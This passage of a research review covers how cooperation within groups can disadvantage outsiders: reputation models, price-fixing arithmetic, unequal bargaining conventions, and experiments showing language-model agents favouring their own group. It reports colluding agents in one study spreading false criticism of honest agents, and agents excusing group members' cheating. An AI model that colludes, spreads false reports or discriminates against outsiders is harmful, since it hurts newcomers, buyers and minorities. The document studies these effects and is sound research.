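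The stricter rule can also win when groups compete. Nakamura and Masuda let some groups use stern judging while others used simple standing. When help was worth only twice what the helper gave up, the stern groups earned more, so simple standing would die out if groups copied the more successful rule. When help was worth six times what the helper gave up, the more common rule tended to have the advantage. A population could therefore adopt the rule that treats outsiders worse simply because it earns more or because most groups already use it.

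### Gossip among language-model agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip can create indirect reciprocity among language-model agents. The agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, choosing one of five tones from praise to criticism. The researchers instructed every agent to pursue its own long-term interest.

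Without gossip, agents running on six of the eight models never helped, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Zhu and colleagues ran each condition only five times, and two models varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of models is uncertain, but the increase from zero in most of them is hard to dismiss.

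Reasoning models responded strongly to incentives. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known last round, after which a good reputation would be useless, while some chat models kept helping. Refusing is sensible for a self-interested agent, but it suggests how such agents might treat outsiders. Someone who can't post to the group's message board is in much the same position as everyone in the runs without gossip, where the reasoning models never helped. Zhu and colleagues didn't test such a mixed population, because all their agents could read and post the same messages.

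When Zhu and colleagues replaced the agents' gossip with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed in advance which number meant good. Even with that agreement, several models did worse than with open-ended messages. Two groups that merged their scores without agreeing on what the scores meant could have the same problem.

Zhu and colleagues first added a greedy agent that never helped, and the others gradually stopped helping it. To see whether gossip could also exclude honest agents, they then added two colluders that never helped anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, partly because they compared public messages with their own experience.

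That is good evidence against one kind of attack, but a gap in average earnings doesn't measure how many honest agents lost help because of a false report. A group could earn more on average than the colluders and still shun a few blameless members. Zhu and colleagues warn in their closing impact statement that such systems could be used to "unfairly ostracize individuals or amplify biases", and they recommend transparency and ways to verify shared messages. Nobody could check a false message about a newcomer against earlier dealings in the group, because the newcomer would have none.

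### Labels and how to fake them

Agents with no records might still favour partners that resemble them. A *group label*, which biologists call a tag, is a visible mark of membership that carries no information about conduct by itself.

Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod showed in *Evolution of Cooperation without Reciprocity* (2001) that simulated agents could often help one another by comparing labels, without remembering past dealings. Each agent has a label, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. It helps any partner whose label differs from its own by no more than its tolerance. Agents that earn more leave more offspring, which inherit both numbers with occasional random changes. Clusters of agents with similar labels formed and helped one another. Dominant clusters periodically collapsed, but new ones replaced them.

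A cheat can exploit a cluster by copying its label. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, members who help each other each gain 2, while a cheat who has the same label and never helps gains 3. The original simulation couldn't produce this cheat because tolerance couldn't fall below zero, so agents with identical labels always helped one another. In 2002, Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt allowed agents to refuse to help others with identical labels, and cooperation broke down.

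Later theorists found solutions to the problem. In some of the models Masuda lists, labels change faster than conduct, so helpers can come to share a new label before cheats adopt it. Nakamura and Masuda consider most of these solutions complicated, which is one reason they looked for a mechanism that works without labels.

Agents can also come to favour insiders because of where they are located. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod placed agents on a grid. Each agent had one of four colours and inherited whether to help neighbours of its own colour and whether to help neighbours of other colours. Offspring appeared next to their parents. By the end, roughly three-quarters of the agents helped their own colour and refused the rest, compared with the quarter expected by chance.

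On the grid, a cheat can exploit helpers for a while, but its offspring, who also cheat, soon surround it and give it nothing. A cluster of agents that help everybody loses out along its border, where neighbours of another colour take help without returning it. Colour is unrelated to conduct at the start, but offspring stay close to their parents, so a neighbour of the same colour is probably a relative with the same habits. The result therefore depends on agents staying near their kin. An AI agent can deal with partners anywhere and copy a label from any of them, so this protection against cheats may be missing.

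Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990) explains how a few cooperators could get started in a population that doesn't cooperate. The newcomers use a *secret handshake*, a signal that the existing population neither sends nor notices. They cooperate with each other and treat everyone else as the existing population already does. They spread because they do no worse than the existing population when they meet its members, and better when they meet each other.

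Whether cooperation lasts depends on the game. In the donation game, a mutant can learn the handshake and then refuse to help. It collects 3 from each real cooperator and gives up nothing, so it spreads and cooperation collapses. In the stag hunt, a mutant that gives the handshake and then hunts rabbit earns only 0.75, less than the 1 it would have earned by hunting stag. A handshake can thus move a whole population to a better convention when faking it earns less than honoring it. Until everyone has switched, agents that use the handshake still follow the old convention with anyone who doesn't know it.

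### Similarity that is harder to copy

A label is easy to fake because an agent can change it without changing its behaviour. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) analyses a signal that depends on the behaviour itself. Two players each submit a policy, a program that chooses for them. Each policy receives a number showing how different the two policies are, with random noise added, and cooperates if the number is at or below its threshold. The difference between two policies is the gap between their thresholds.

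In the paper's main example, the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one player cheats a little by lowering its threshold to 0.9, the gap of 0.1 adds to the noise on both sides. The cheating player's policy then cooperates 80% of the time and its partner's 90%. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the cheating player saves 0.2 in costs but loses 0.3 in benefits. It can't defect more without making its policy look less similar to its partner's, so it has no incentive to cheat.

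The paper also proves a folk theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, any outcome that gives both players at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent can be an equilibrium. Some of these equilibria are bad. In the example above, two players with thresholds of 0 or below never cooperate, and neither gains by changing alone. In the paper's experiments, machine-learning policies that started from random settings generally learned to defect. Policies first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

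Similarity-based cooperation can also lead agents to defect against harmless strangers. Suppose a policy with a threshold of 3 meets one with a threshold of 1. The gap of 2 is within the first policy's threshold but exceeds the second's, so the first always cooperates and the second always defects. An agent willing to cooperate more widely would therefore be exploited because it differs from the group.

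The protection against fakes depends on how accurate the measurement is. The paper suggests that a mediator might supply this measurement, or that agents might see that their policies came from the same code. But a cheat could take the shared code and change only the line that decides whether to help. If the measurement missed that change, common code would be another label that cheats could fake.

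### Generosity and hostility together

In all these models, outsiders go without help, but nobody attacks them. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated groups whose members could also be hostile. Each agent inherits two traits. It is either an altruist, which gives up some of its own payoff to help group members, or not, and it is either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Altruists earn less than groupmates who take without giving, and parochial agents miss the gains from peaceful dealings with outsiders.

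Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread alone under the conditions that Choi and Bowles considered likely for early humans, but the two could spread together. Parochial agents made war between groups more likely. Groups with more parochial altruists, who did the fighting, were more likely to win, and the winners' offspring replaced the losers. These victories made up for what parochial altruists lost in everyday life. The simulated populations tended to settle into either frequent war with many parochial altruists or peace among tolerant non-altruists.

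The result holds only if groups fight often enough, members willing to risk themselves help their side win, and winning groups replace losing ones. Without such wars, both traits would only be a disadvantage. Competition between groups doesn't have to favour hostility, though. Masuda argues that it could sustain either favouritism or full cooperation across groups, depending on the judging rules, even when too few meetings happen within groups for *br* > *c* to hold. For AI agents, the closest parallel may be a company that retires one set of agents and makes more copies of another. This would favour hostile agents only if their treatment of outsiders improved the results the company uses to choose between them.

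## When does cooperation inside a group make outsiders worse off, and why does it last?

In most of the reputation models, a coalition's members help only each other. But members can also gain by taking something from outsiders, as the five buyers' favoured suppliers would if they agreed on a surcharge. Price fixing is a good first example because simple arithmetic is enough to compare the members' gain with the outsiders' loss.

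### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two firms are the only makers of a part that costs 10 per unit to produce, and the price depends on how many units they sell between them:

price = 100 − total quantity

If the firms compete, each sells the quantity that earns it the most given what the other sells, and both end up selling 30 units. The price is then 40, and the firms make a profit of 30 on each of the 60 units, or 1,800 together. The buyers also gain 1,800, which economists call the buyers' surplus. Some would have paid almost 100 and others barely more than 40, so on average they pay 30 less than the part is worth to them.

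If the firms collude, they do best by selling 45 units at a price of 55. Their joint profit rises by 225, while the buyers' surplus falls by 787.5, three and a half times as much. The buyers pay an extra 675 for the 45 units they still buy and lose another 112.5 of surplus on the 15 they no longer buy. The firms collect the 675 but forgo 450 of profit on those 15 units.

The same firms could cooperate and help buyers if they shared production methods that cut the unit cost to 4 and kept competing for customers.

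| | Units sold | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Fix prices | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 |
| Share methods and compete | 64 | 36 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

The sellers earn about as much from sharing methods as from fixing prices, so an observer who saw only their profits couldn't tell whether they were helping or exploiting the buyers.

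Each colluding firm is tempted to cheat its partner. If the other firm keeps to its 22.5 units, a cheat does best by selling 33.75, which earns it about 1,139 instead of 1,012.5. But suppose the other firm responds by competing in every later round, so that the cheat earns 900 from then on. Whether cheating pays then depends on the discount factor δ, which is what a payoff in the next round is worth today as a fraction of its face value. It is low if the firm is impatient or if the relationship may soon end. Collusion holds when

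1,012.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,139.06 + 900δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of colluding forever, and the right side is the value of cheating once and then competing. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (1,139.06 − 1,012.5)/(1,139.06 − 900) = 9/17

or about 0.53.

The same condition applies to benign cooperation. In general, δ must be at least (cheating − cooperating)/(cheating − punishment), where each word stands for the payoff from it. The buyers' loss isn't part of this formula. In the donation game, the threshold is *c*/*b*, so two neighbours who can each give up 9 to do the other a favour worth 17 need exactly as much patience as the two colluding firms.

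Better monitoring therefore helps both kinds of cooperation. If a firm could cheat for two rounds before its partner noticed, collusion would require δ² ≥ 9/17, or a δ of at least about 0.73. A shared record that exposes cheating after one round lowers the requirement to 0.53 for both price fixers and good neighbours.

Less patient firms can still collude to some extent. At δ = 0.36, they can't sustain a price of 55, but they can hold sales at 50 units and the price at 50. They then gain 200 between them, and the buyers lose 550.

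Cartels are usually vulnerable to new firms, which their high prices attract. If the two firms kept selling 45 units, a third firm with the same costs would maximize its profit by selling 22.5, and the price would fall to 32.5. But if the buyers' agents choose suppliers by their record alone, the third firm, which has no record, gets no orders and the price stays at 55. The buyers' caution then unintentionally protects the firms that are overcharging them. Guilds and cartels have often created such barriers deliberately. The arithmetic is the same whether people or pricing programs run the firms, but it doesn't show whether such programs collude in practice, which requires evidence.

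### How an unequal split becomes a convention

Collusion between sellers lasts because it remains profitable for them, and if it broke down, they would have the same reason to start again. Unequal treatment that began by accident can also last if it becomes a *convention*, a pattern that each agent follows because it expects the others to.

Suppose two agents have 10 to divide, such as the savings from working together. Each demands 4, 5 or 6 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. The table shows what an agent receives for each pair of demands, and its average against partners who make the three demands equally often.

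| | Partner demands 4 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 4** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Demand 5** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| **Demand 6** | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

*Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) explains that a population without visible groups usually learns to divide the 10 equally, because 5 is the only demand that uses up the whole amount when both agents make it. Sometimes the population gets stuck in a mixture instead, with two-thirds of agents demanding 4 and the rest demanding 6. Everyone then averages only 4, because many pairs ask for less or more than 10 in total.

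When agents can see which group a partner belongs to, they can make one demand of insiders and another of outsiders. Equal division between the groups is still stable, but so is a convention in which one group always demands 6 from the other and gets it. This convention wastes nothing, and neither side can do better by changing its demand alone.

Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, simulated how two groups would arrive at one of these conventions. In his model, demands that earn more than a group's average become more common in that group. When the groups were the same size, they divided equally in nearly 60% of runs, and each group got the larger share in about half of the rest. When one group made up 1% of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62% of runs and the larger share in fewer than 7%.

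The two groups differed in how fast they learned, though they had the same abilities and preferences and neither was prejudiced. If a minority makes up 10% of a population and everyone meets at random, its members meet the majority in 90% of their dealings, while majority members meet the minority in only 10% of theirs. Each minority member gets nine times as much practice with the other group, so the minority tends to learn first. Early on, when demands are still mixed, it learns that demanding 4 is safest. By the time the majority has learned much about the minority, most of the minority is demanding 4, and the majority does best by demanding 6.

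In some partnerships between species, the one that evolves more slowly gets the better deal, which biologists call the Red King effect. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar advantage in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, since only the other can still swerve. A purchasing agent whose owner has fixed its demands in advance may have the same advantage over a supplier's agent that adapts.

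The effect depends on the payoffs. If the possible demands were 2, 5 and 8, they would earn an average of 2, 3.33 and 2.67 against opponents who made each demand equally often, so the lowest demand would no longer be a good one to learn first. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) simulated agents who remember the last few demands they met from each group and choose the best reply. The minority tended to do worse when the lowest demand was 3 or more. When it was 1 or 2, the minority had a slight advantage, though the two groups usually took equal shares. Risk aversion turned that advantage into a disadvantage because it made a small but certain share more attractive.

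Agents' opening demands also affected which group got more. In one set of O'Connor's simulations, the minority made up 10% of the population and the lowest demand was 3. As agents became more likely to open with the highest demand against a group they had never met, the majority's chance of getting the larger share rose from 20% to about 85%. Both groups were equally aggressive at first, but the minority faced aggression more often and adapted to it sooner.

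Bruner found no effect when a fixed fraction of each group adjusted in every round to whatever the other group was currently doing, because both groups then learned at the same speed, however rarely their members met. The same might be true of agents that learn from a common log of everyone's dealings instead of their own experience. He also found that minorities did better than majorities in a game where two groups prefer different meeting places but would rather meet at either one than not meet. With a minority of 5%, over 64% of runs settled on the minority's preferred place.

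In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) looked for the effect in 14 sessions with 112 people playing for real money. Each session split people into a group of six and a group of two, and they played only with members of the other group. Members of the smaller group therefore played all 100 rounds, while members of the larger group played about 33 each. Participants did not know about the groups. They could demand 4 or 6, but not half, because people in laboratory experiments strongly favour equal splits.

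In the first 20 rounds, both groups demanded 4 about equally often. In the last 20, the smaller group did so 69% of the time and the larger group 50%. The sessions varied a lot. In one, the smaller group demanded 4 every time and the larger group only 8% of the time, while in another the larger group mostly gave way. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The result also doesn't show that people would drift into an unequal split when an equal one was possible, because nobody could demand 5.

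### Why a lone holdout fails

Once the minority always demands 4 and the majority always demands 6, a minority member who demands 5 gets nothing. Demanding 5 yields more on average than demanding 4 only when more than four-fifths of the majority have stopped demanding 6, since 5 × 4/5 = 4. Even if half the majority switched to demanding 5, a minority member who did the same would average only 2.5, so demanding 4 would still be better.

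The minority can force a change with fewer people. If a fraction *h* of the minority holds out for 5, a majority member averages 6(1 − *h*) by demanding 6 and gets a certain 5 by demanding 5. Demanding 5 is better once *h* exceeds one-sixth, so in a minority of ten, two holdouts would be enough.

But those two earn nothing from the majority until it adjusts, and it adjusts slowly. In a population of 100, a majority member meets one of the two holdouts in only about one of every fifty dealings. The majority's lack of practice with the minority therefore helps preserve the unequal convention it helped create.

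A holdout whose demands fail ten times gives up 40, and then needs 40 dealings at an extra 1 each to recover it. The eight members who kept demanding 4 lose nothing meanwhile and get the better terms afterwards. Each member of the minority would therefore prefer someone else to hold out. O'Connor concludes that moral education and training against bias may do little on their own, because enough people have to change their demands together. This may be why social change so often involves protest, and why it helps if disadvantaged people have somewhere to meet and coordinate.

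This is lock-in because the convention outlasts the chance events that started it. Whether it also harms the minority depends on what it is compared with. Minority members would get 5 under equal division, an average of 4 in the disorderly mixture of 4s and 6s, and nothing if the groups never dealt with each other. Calling the convention exploitative therefore assumes that equal division was a realistic alternative. In Bruner's simulations it often was, at least for groups of similar size.

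Unequal power makes the convention harder to break. In the simple game, both sides get nothing when bargaining fails. If majority members could instead count on 2, more than a quarter of the minority would have to hold out before the majority did better by demanding 5. If they could count on 4, more than half would. A fallback also helps the minority. If its members could get 3 elsewhere, they would lose only 1 each time bargaining failed, and they would do better by demanding 5 once more than half of the majority had settled for 5.

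In several models O'Connor describes, the group with the better fallback usually gets the larger share. A few powerful members can secure the larger share for the whole group, because their partners apply what they learn to everyone with the same label. In her 2019 book, *The Origins of Unfairness*, a larger share today also improves a group's fallback tomorrow, so one group always ends up with a lasting advantage. This reinforcing loop resembles the one between trust and orders, except that the group accumulates bargaining power instead of a good record.

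Even these models leave out force. *White Supremacy and Evolutionary Games* (2019) questions whether learning that a small share was the best they could get can explain the position of enslaved people in America, whom their enslavers controlled through extreme violence. O'Connor accepts that the models miss much of this history. She notes that the philosopher Charles Mills, in *The Racial Contract* (1997), describes an agreement among white people that excludes everyone else, not a bargain between two groups. If the majority can punish holdouts, a holdout whose demand fails loses more than the deal. With a punishment that takes 6 from each such holdout, demanding 5 would be better than accepting the small share only after more than ten-elevenths of the majority had given way.

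### How long equal division takes to win

Agents sometimes make unusual demands, by mistake or to try something new, and enough such demands close together can topple a convention. Peyton Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) works out which convention best survives them. The easiest way out of the 6–4 split is for more than a sixth of the disadvantaged group to demand 5. The easiest way out of equal division is for more than a fifth of one group to demand 6, after which the other group does better by demanding 4. Equal division takes more unusual demands to topple, so over a long enough period the population spends more time there, and almost all of its time if such demands are rare enough.

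*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates agents who bargain by demanding 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. The agents usually chose the best reply to the demands they remembered. In one run with 50 agents in each group, members of each group were sharing equally among themselves within 225 rounds, while one group took 70% in its dealings with the other. In another run, the disadvantaged group also failed to settle on how to divide the pie among its own members, so it lost out both internally and with the other group.

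To measure how long bad arrangements last, Axtell and colleagues first studied populations without labels, in which agents were stuck demanding either 30% or 70% and often clashed. The average wait for equal division grew exponentially with the length of the agents' memory and with the size of the population. Ten agents who each remembered 13 dealings took more than 100,000 rounds to reach it, and with a memory of 18 dealings, they took about a million. For unequal conventions between groups, the change was too rare to measure, even with ten agents per group and a memory of ten dealings, which should have made change fairly easy.

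The best-reply rule explains why this is so rare. An agent that is used to getting 70% will switch to 50% only if at least three of its last ten partners from the other group demanded half. If a tenth of all demands are random, about one in thirty will be an accidental demand for half, and the chance of three or more in ten is about 1 in 270. Even then, only one agent has switched. Members of the disadvantaged group won't start demanding half until at least seven of their last ten partners from the advantaged group have stopped demanding 70%.

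Axtell and colleagues remark that people can't have a million dealings each. Software agents could, since at one dealing per second a million takes less than twelve days. They may also have longer memories than people and make fewer random choices, both of which would make unfair conventions last longer. Without knowing how quickly a particular system's agents deal with each other, how much they remember and how often they choose at random, nobody can say whether its unfair conventions would last for days or centuries.

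The wait also depends on who deals with whom and how they learn. Axtell and colleagues point out that change can come much sooner when agents deal mainly with neighbours, because a small local group can switch before the rest of the population. Nax (2015) analysed a different learning rule for bargaining, under which the expected wait for an almost equal split is quadratic rather than exponential.

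### Longer memories and movable labels

Young's result favours equal division only if both sides remember the same number of past dealings. He also proved that the side with the shorter memory gets less in the long run, because a few unusual demands make up more of what it remembers and so change its behaviour more easily. O'Connor explains that memory length weights the final division. If both sides care only about the amount they receive, a side that remembers twice as many dealings as the other gets about two-thirds of the total. When memories vary within a group, the member with the shortest memory determines what the whole group gets.

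Sharing a record also lets the five buyers draw on far more dealings than a supplier that relies on its own experience. A convention about how to divide savings would therefore tend to favour the buyers, even if they never agreed to bargain as a bloc. O'Connor reports similar findings by Edoardo Gallo for groups whose members have more contacts to learn from. In Gallo's experiment with people, the less connected groups did worse on average. Waiting would not correct this kind of inequality, because the long-run outcome is unequal.

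The agents in these models respond only to what their partners did in the past. An agent that could plan might accept losses now to get better terms later. Suppose it expects the majority to concede after ten failed dealings if it and enough others hold out. Getting 5 from then on is worth at least as much as getting 4 throughout only if δ¹⁰ ≥ 0.8, which requires a δ of about 0.98. Holding out therefore takes much more patience than collusion between two sellers, which requires a δ of 0.53. A majority that can also plan may try to outlast the holdouts.

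In the models so far, nobody can change groups. O'Connor describes work by Mihaela Popa, Roland Muhlenbernd and Jeremy Wyatt in which agents could switch labels. Unfair conventions disappeared because agents getting the smaller share adopted the label of those getting more. Outcomes can also become fairer when agents sometimes misread labels. In Bruner's model, a minority of 25% lost out more often than it would have if the two groups were the same size, but only if agents recognised each other's group more than 95% of the time. With more mistakes than that, equal division became overwhelmingly likely.

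The advantaged side has a reason to prevent such confusion. Popa and colleagues found that powerful agents gain by adopting marks that set them apart. In another study O'Connor describes, Liam Kofi Bright and colleagues found that powerful groups learn to pay attention to marks that are clear and hard to change.

Software agents can easily change a name or a badge, so a convention based on one might not last. A track record is much harder to copy, because a new supplier can't take over another's ten years of good deliveries. Groups based on past dealings therefore come closer to the fixed groups in the models. But a supplier can build its own record with the buyers if they deal with it at all, since even deliveries on poor terms add to that record. If the buyers take account of it, the supplier may eventually get the terms they give their regular partners.

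## Do AI agents favour their own group more as they build a shared history?

The models of reputation and bargaining derive outcomes from a fixed learning rule. Nobody writes such a rule for a language-model agent, so only experiments can show whether these agents form closed groups. With most of the language models tested so far, agents favour their own group more after a shared history, mainly because they copy what they have seen its members do. Agents running on a few of the newest models never start favouring anyone.

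### Labels and growing trust

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated groups of 20 agents, each split evenly between two meaningless labels, Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the program paired one agent with a random partner, and the agent chose one of six actions, such as paying a compliment, cooperating, criticising or giving a neutral reply. Every agent had a trust score for every other agent, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, cooperation raised it by 0.2, and a neutral reply didn't change it. Agents saw their scores before they acted, so trust could affect how they treated each other.

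When agents couldn't see their partners' labels, their average trust in insiders and outsiders differed by less than 0.01 on all six models. When they could, they trusted insiders more, by 0.014 to 0.100, and the gap was still widening at turn 500. The agents more often complimented insiders and more often gave outsiders a neutral reply, but they didn't become more hostile. One agent, described in its prompt as "diplomatic and fair", trusted two partners equally but complimented the one from its own group and only greeted the other. Anyone who counted compliments and criticisms without checking who received them would miss this bias.

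Showing group labels lowered trust in outsiders without necessarily raising trust among insiders. Agents running on the model Falcon 3 trusted each other at about 0.67 on average when labels were hidden. When labels were visible, trust among insiders stayed at 0.67 and trust in outsiders fell to 0.62.

The widening gap fits the trust loop, but a constant bias would also have produced it. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair had only about 2.6 dealings on average in 500 turns. On Falcon 3, a dealing with an insider raised trust by 0.021 more than a dealing with an outsider, which adds up to 0.055 over 2.6 dealings, more than the 0.046 gap that Lee measured. The same calculation also exceeds the measured gap for the other five models. The results therefore show that labels affect treatment and that unequal treatment builds up in the trust scores, but not that rising trust made the agents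 more partial. They also can't show whether agents would drop outsiders, because the program chose everyone's partners.

Lee also told the agents that the groups were competing, but this didn't generally increase the bias. Three of the models responded by complimenting almost everybody, which left them little room to favour their own group. All six models were small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

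### When giving has a price

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) aimed to separate the effect of a group label from the effect of shared history. Eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent sees a log of what it gave, what it received and from whom, and which group everyone belongs to.

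Each agent then makes a series of one-off choices between an insider and an outsider, without remembering its other choices. The choices come in matched versions that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent sees the log, whether it sees the candidates' labels, or whether the candidates are old partners or strangers. Favouritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's. Chen ran about 4,400 of these small societies on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the six most important tests on three Claude models.

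In earlier experiments of this kind, agents gave up nothing by favouring their own group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), for example, the agent dividing the points can't keep any for itself. Chen ran one version with this rule and another in which the agent could keep points. With no shared history, the group label alone made GPT-4.1 mini give the insider 6.2 points more than the outsider when it couldn't keep points, but only 1.8 more when it could. Across the twelve models with a sizeable label effect, the median gap fell from about 6 points to about 2.

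Part of this fall occurs because an agent that keeps points has fewer to give away. In one of Chen's checks on the wording of the task, the agent kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. If the agent divides the other six points with a gap of 2.6, the insider gets 4.3 and the outsider 1.7, so the insider still receives more than 70% of what the agent gives. A bare label therefore moves far fewer points when the agent can keep some for itself, but it can still strongly influence how the agent divides the rest.

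### What a shared history adds

In the costly version, seeing the log of ten rounds raised GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism by another 3.8 points. By Chen's count, history increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect was about 3.5 to 8 points out of 10 in 11 of them, 2.5 in GPT-4o and 0.7 in GPT-4o mini. History raised GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism by 7.8 points on top of a label effect of 2.3, so the model gave almost everything to the insider.

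The effect grew as Chen increased the number of rounds from 0 to 20. In GPT-5.6 Terra it came close to its maximum after two rounds, while in GPT-4.1 and o3 it was still rising somewhere between ten and twenty. It also extended to strangers. Chen added one line to the log to announce that two agents, one with each label, had joined and had not yet dealt with anyone. The shared history raised GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism towards the stranger with its own label by 3.5 points.

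Most of what insiders gained came from points that the agents would otherwise have kept. Without a shared history, agents on all but two of the models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. With one, they kept at most 2.8. Without a history, GPT-5.6 Terra kept at least 3.4 points and gave the insider 2.3 more than the outsider, so the outsider got at most about 2.2. With a history, Terra gave all ten points to the insider, who gained at least 5.6, while the outsider lost at most about 2.2. In this case, the outsider mainly missed out on the points that Terra stopped keeping, and lost much less of what it had been getting before.

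Chen tested whether agents were responding to the labels or to particular partners they remembered by giving the candidates new names and leaving the log unchanged. The new names cut favouritism to about zero on 14 of the 15 models when labels were also hidden, but made little or no difference when labels were visible. So agents that favoured insiders without seeing a label were recognising individuals whose group they already knew. Hiding labels does not remove the bias once agents know their partners' groups. Lee's agents showed no bias with hidden labels because they had never learned those groups.

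The size of these effects depends on how the task is worded. When Chen rewrote the instructions as plain prose, the history effect disappeared on GPT-4.1 mini. On nine stronger models, the history effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong claim only for those nine. Each result also rests on four to eight societies per condition. More importantly for the trust loop, a partner in a points game cannot fail at a task, so the experiment tests whether agents treat partners better after a shared history, but not whether they learn which partners are reliable.

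### What the agents copy

Chen next replaced the real logs with invented ones to control exactly what each agent had seen. The table shows the favouritism under four of these histories, in points out of 10. A negative number means the outsider got more.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Agent's own group favours the other | Each group favours itself, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
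|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

With all fifteen OpenAI models, agents favoured their own group by at most 1.6 points after an even-handed history, and they favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have no fixed loyalty to it.

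Agents that only repaid individuals would produce a similar reversal, because an insider who favours the other group has also given the agent less. But repayment can't explain why history affected the treatment of strangers, who had given nothing. It also can't explain why thirteen of the fifteen models still favoured the insider by at least 4.5 points when the log contained only the agent's own past choices. They apparently did so because they had done so before, so an agent's own habit may be enough to keep favouritism going.

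An individual's conduct does matter when it conflicts with the group's. In the last column of the table, the outsider had always been generous to the agent and the insider always stingy. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, but the four smallest still gave more to the insider. This test hid the labels. When Chen displayed them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o again slightly favoured the stingy insider.

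With the more capable models, an outsider with a good personal record can thus overcome the group's habits, but a newcomer has no record. In another experiment, agents could choose between an established member of their group and someone who had just joined it. On 11 of the 15 models, the established member got about 9 points and the newcomer about 1. This suggests that the five purchasing agents would still favour a supplier with a history over a new one with the right badge.

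### Populations that never take sides

In the games that used real histories, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of its 592 replies. Its agents therefore saw only even splits, and no favouritism developed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly from the start, with or without a cost to giving.

This even-handedness may not last when agents see groups favouring their own members. As the table shows, Astra and Sonnet 5.5 favoured insiders by more than 5 points after reading a log in which each group favoured itself. Astra followed the other agents' choices more than its own. Its favouritism was 5.0 points when the log showed only their choices, and 0.2 points when it showed only its own. By contrast, Opus 5.5 copied a group that favoured outsiders but hardly copied one that favoured insiders.

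A company that adds such agents to an existing network should therefore consider the network's past conduct as well as the model. For the same reason, designers can take the fairly simple precaution of making sure that the first dealings agents see are even-handed.

### Betrayal, repair and leaving

Lock-in also requires the favouritism to last. Chen tested this by adding five invented rounds in which two members of the agent's own group targeted the agent while the rest of the group went along. On all 15 models, agents then identified more with the other group than with their own. On 12 models, they also gave much less to insiders who had taken no part. They mostly kept the points for themselves rather than giving them to outsiders.

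Agents did not recover from the betrayal when no one tried to repair the damage. Chen compared this with three attempts at repair: an apology by the two offenders, the return of the stolen points, and a public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group. All three helped, and the reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal began to give way to neutral play, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured insiders by 2.3 points with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. On the stronger models, the victim still gave the offenders almost nothing.

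Members benefit from this kind of repair, but it also restores the gap between them and outsiders. A group that disciplines its own cheats may end up treating outsiders worse than one that is falling apart. Agents can also become less willing to object to cheating when the rest of their group excuses it. In another scenario, where a member was caught cheating, 96% to 100% of agents on 14 of the models gave up a point to disown it publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheat, the share that did so dropped to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3.

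Chen also tested whether agents would leave their group. In societies with a rich, a middling and a poor group, every agent got a free offer to switch groups and keep its wealth. Out of 2,304 offers, agents on eight models accepted none, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. When the richest other group invited them, all the agents on GPT-4o mini and 93% of those on GPT-4o switched, but at most 3% did on six models whose agents had strongly favoured their own group after a shared history.

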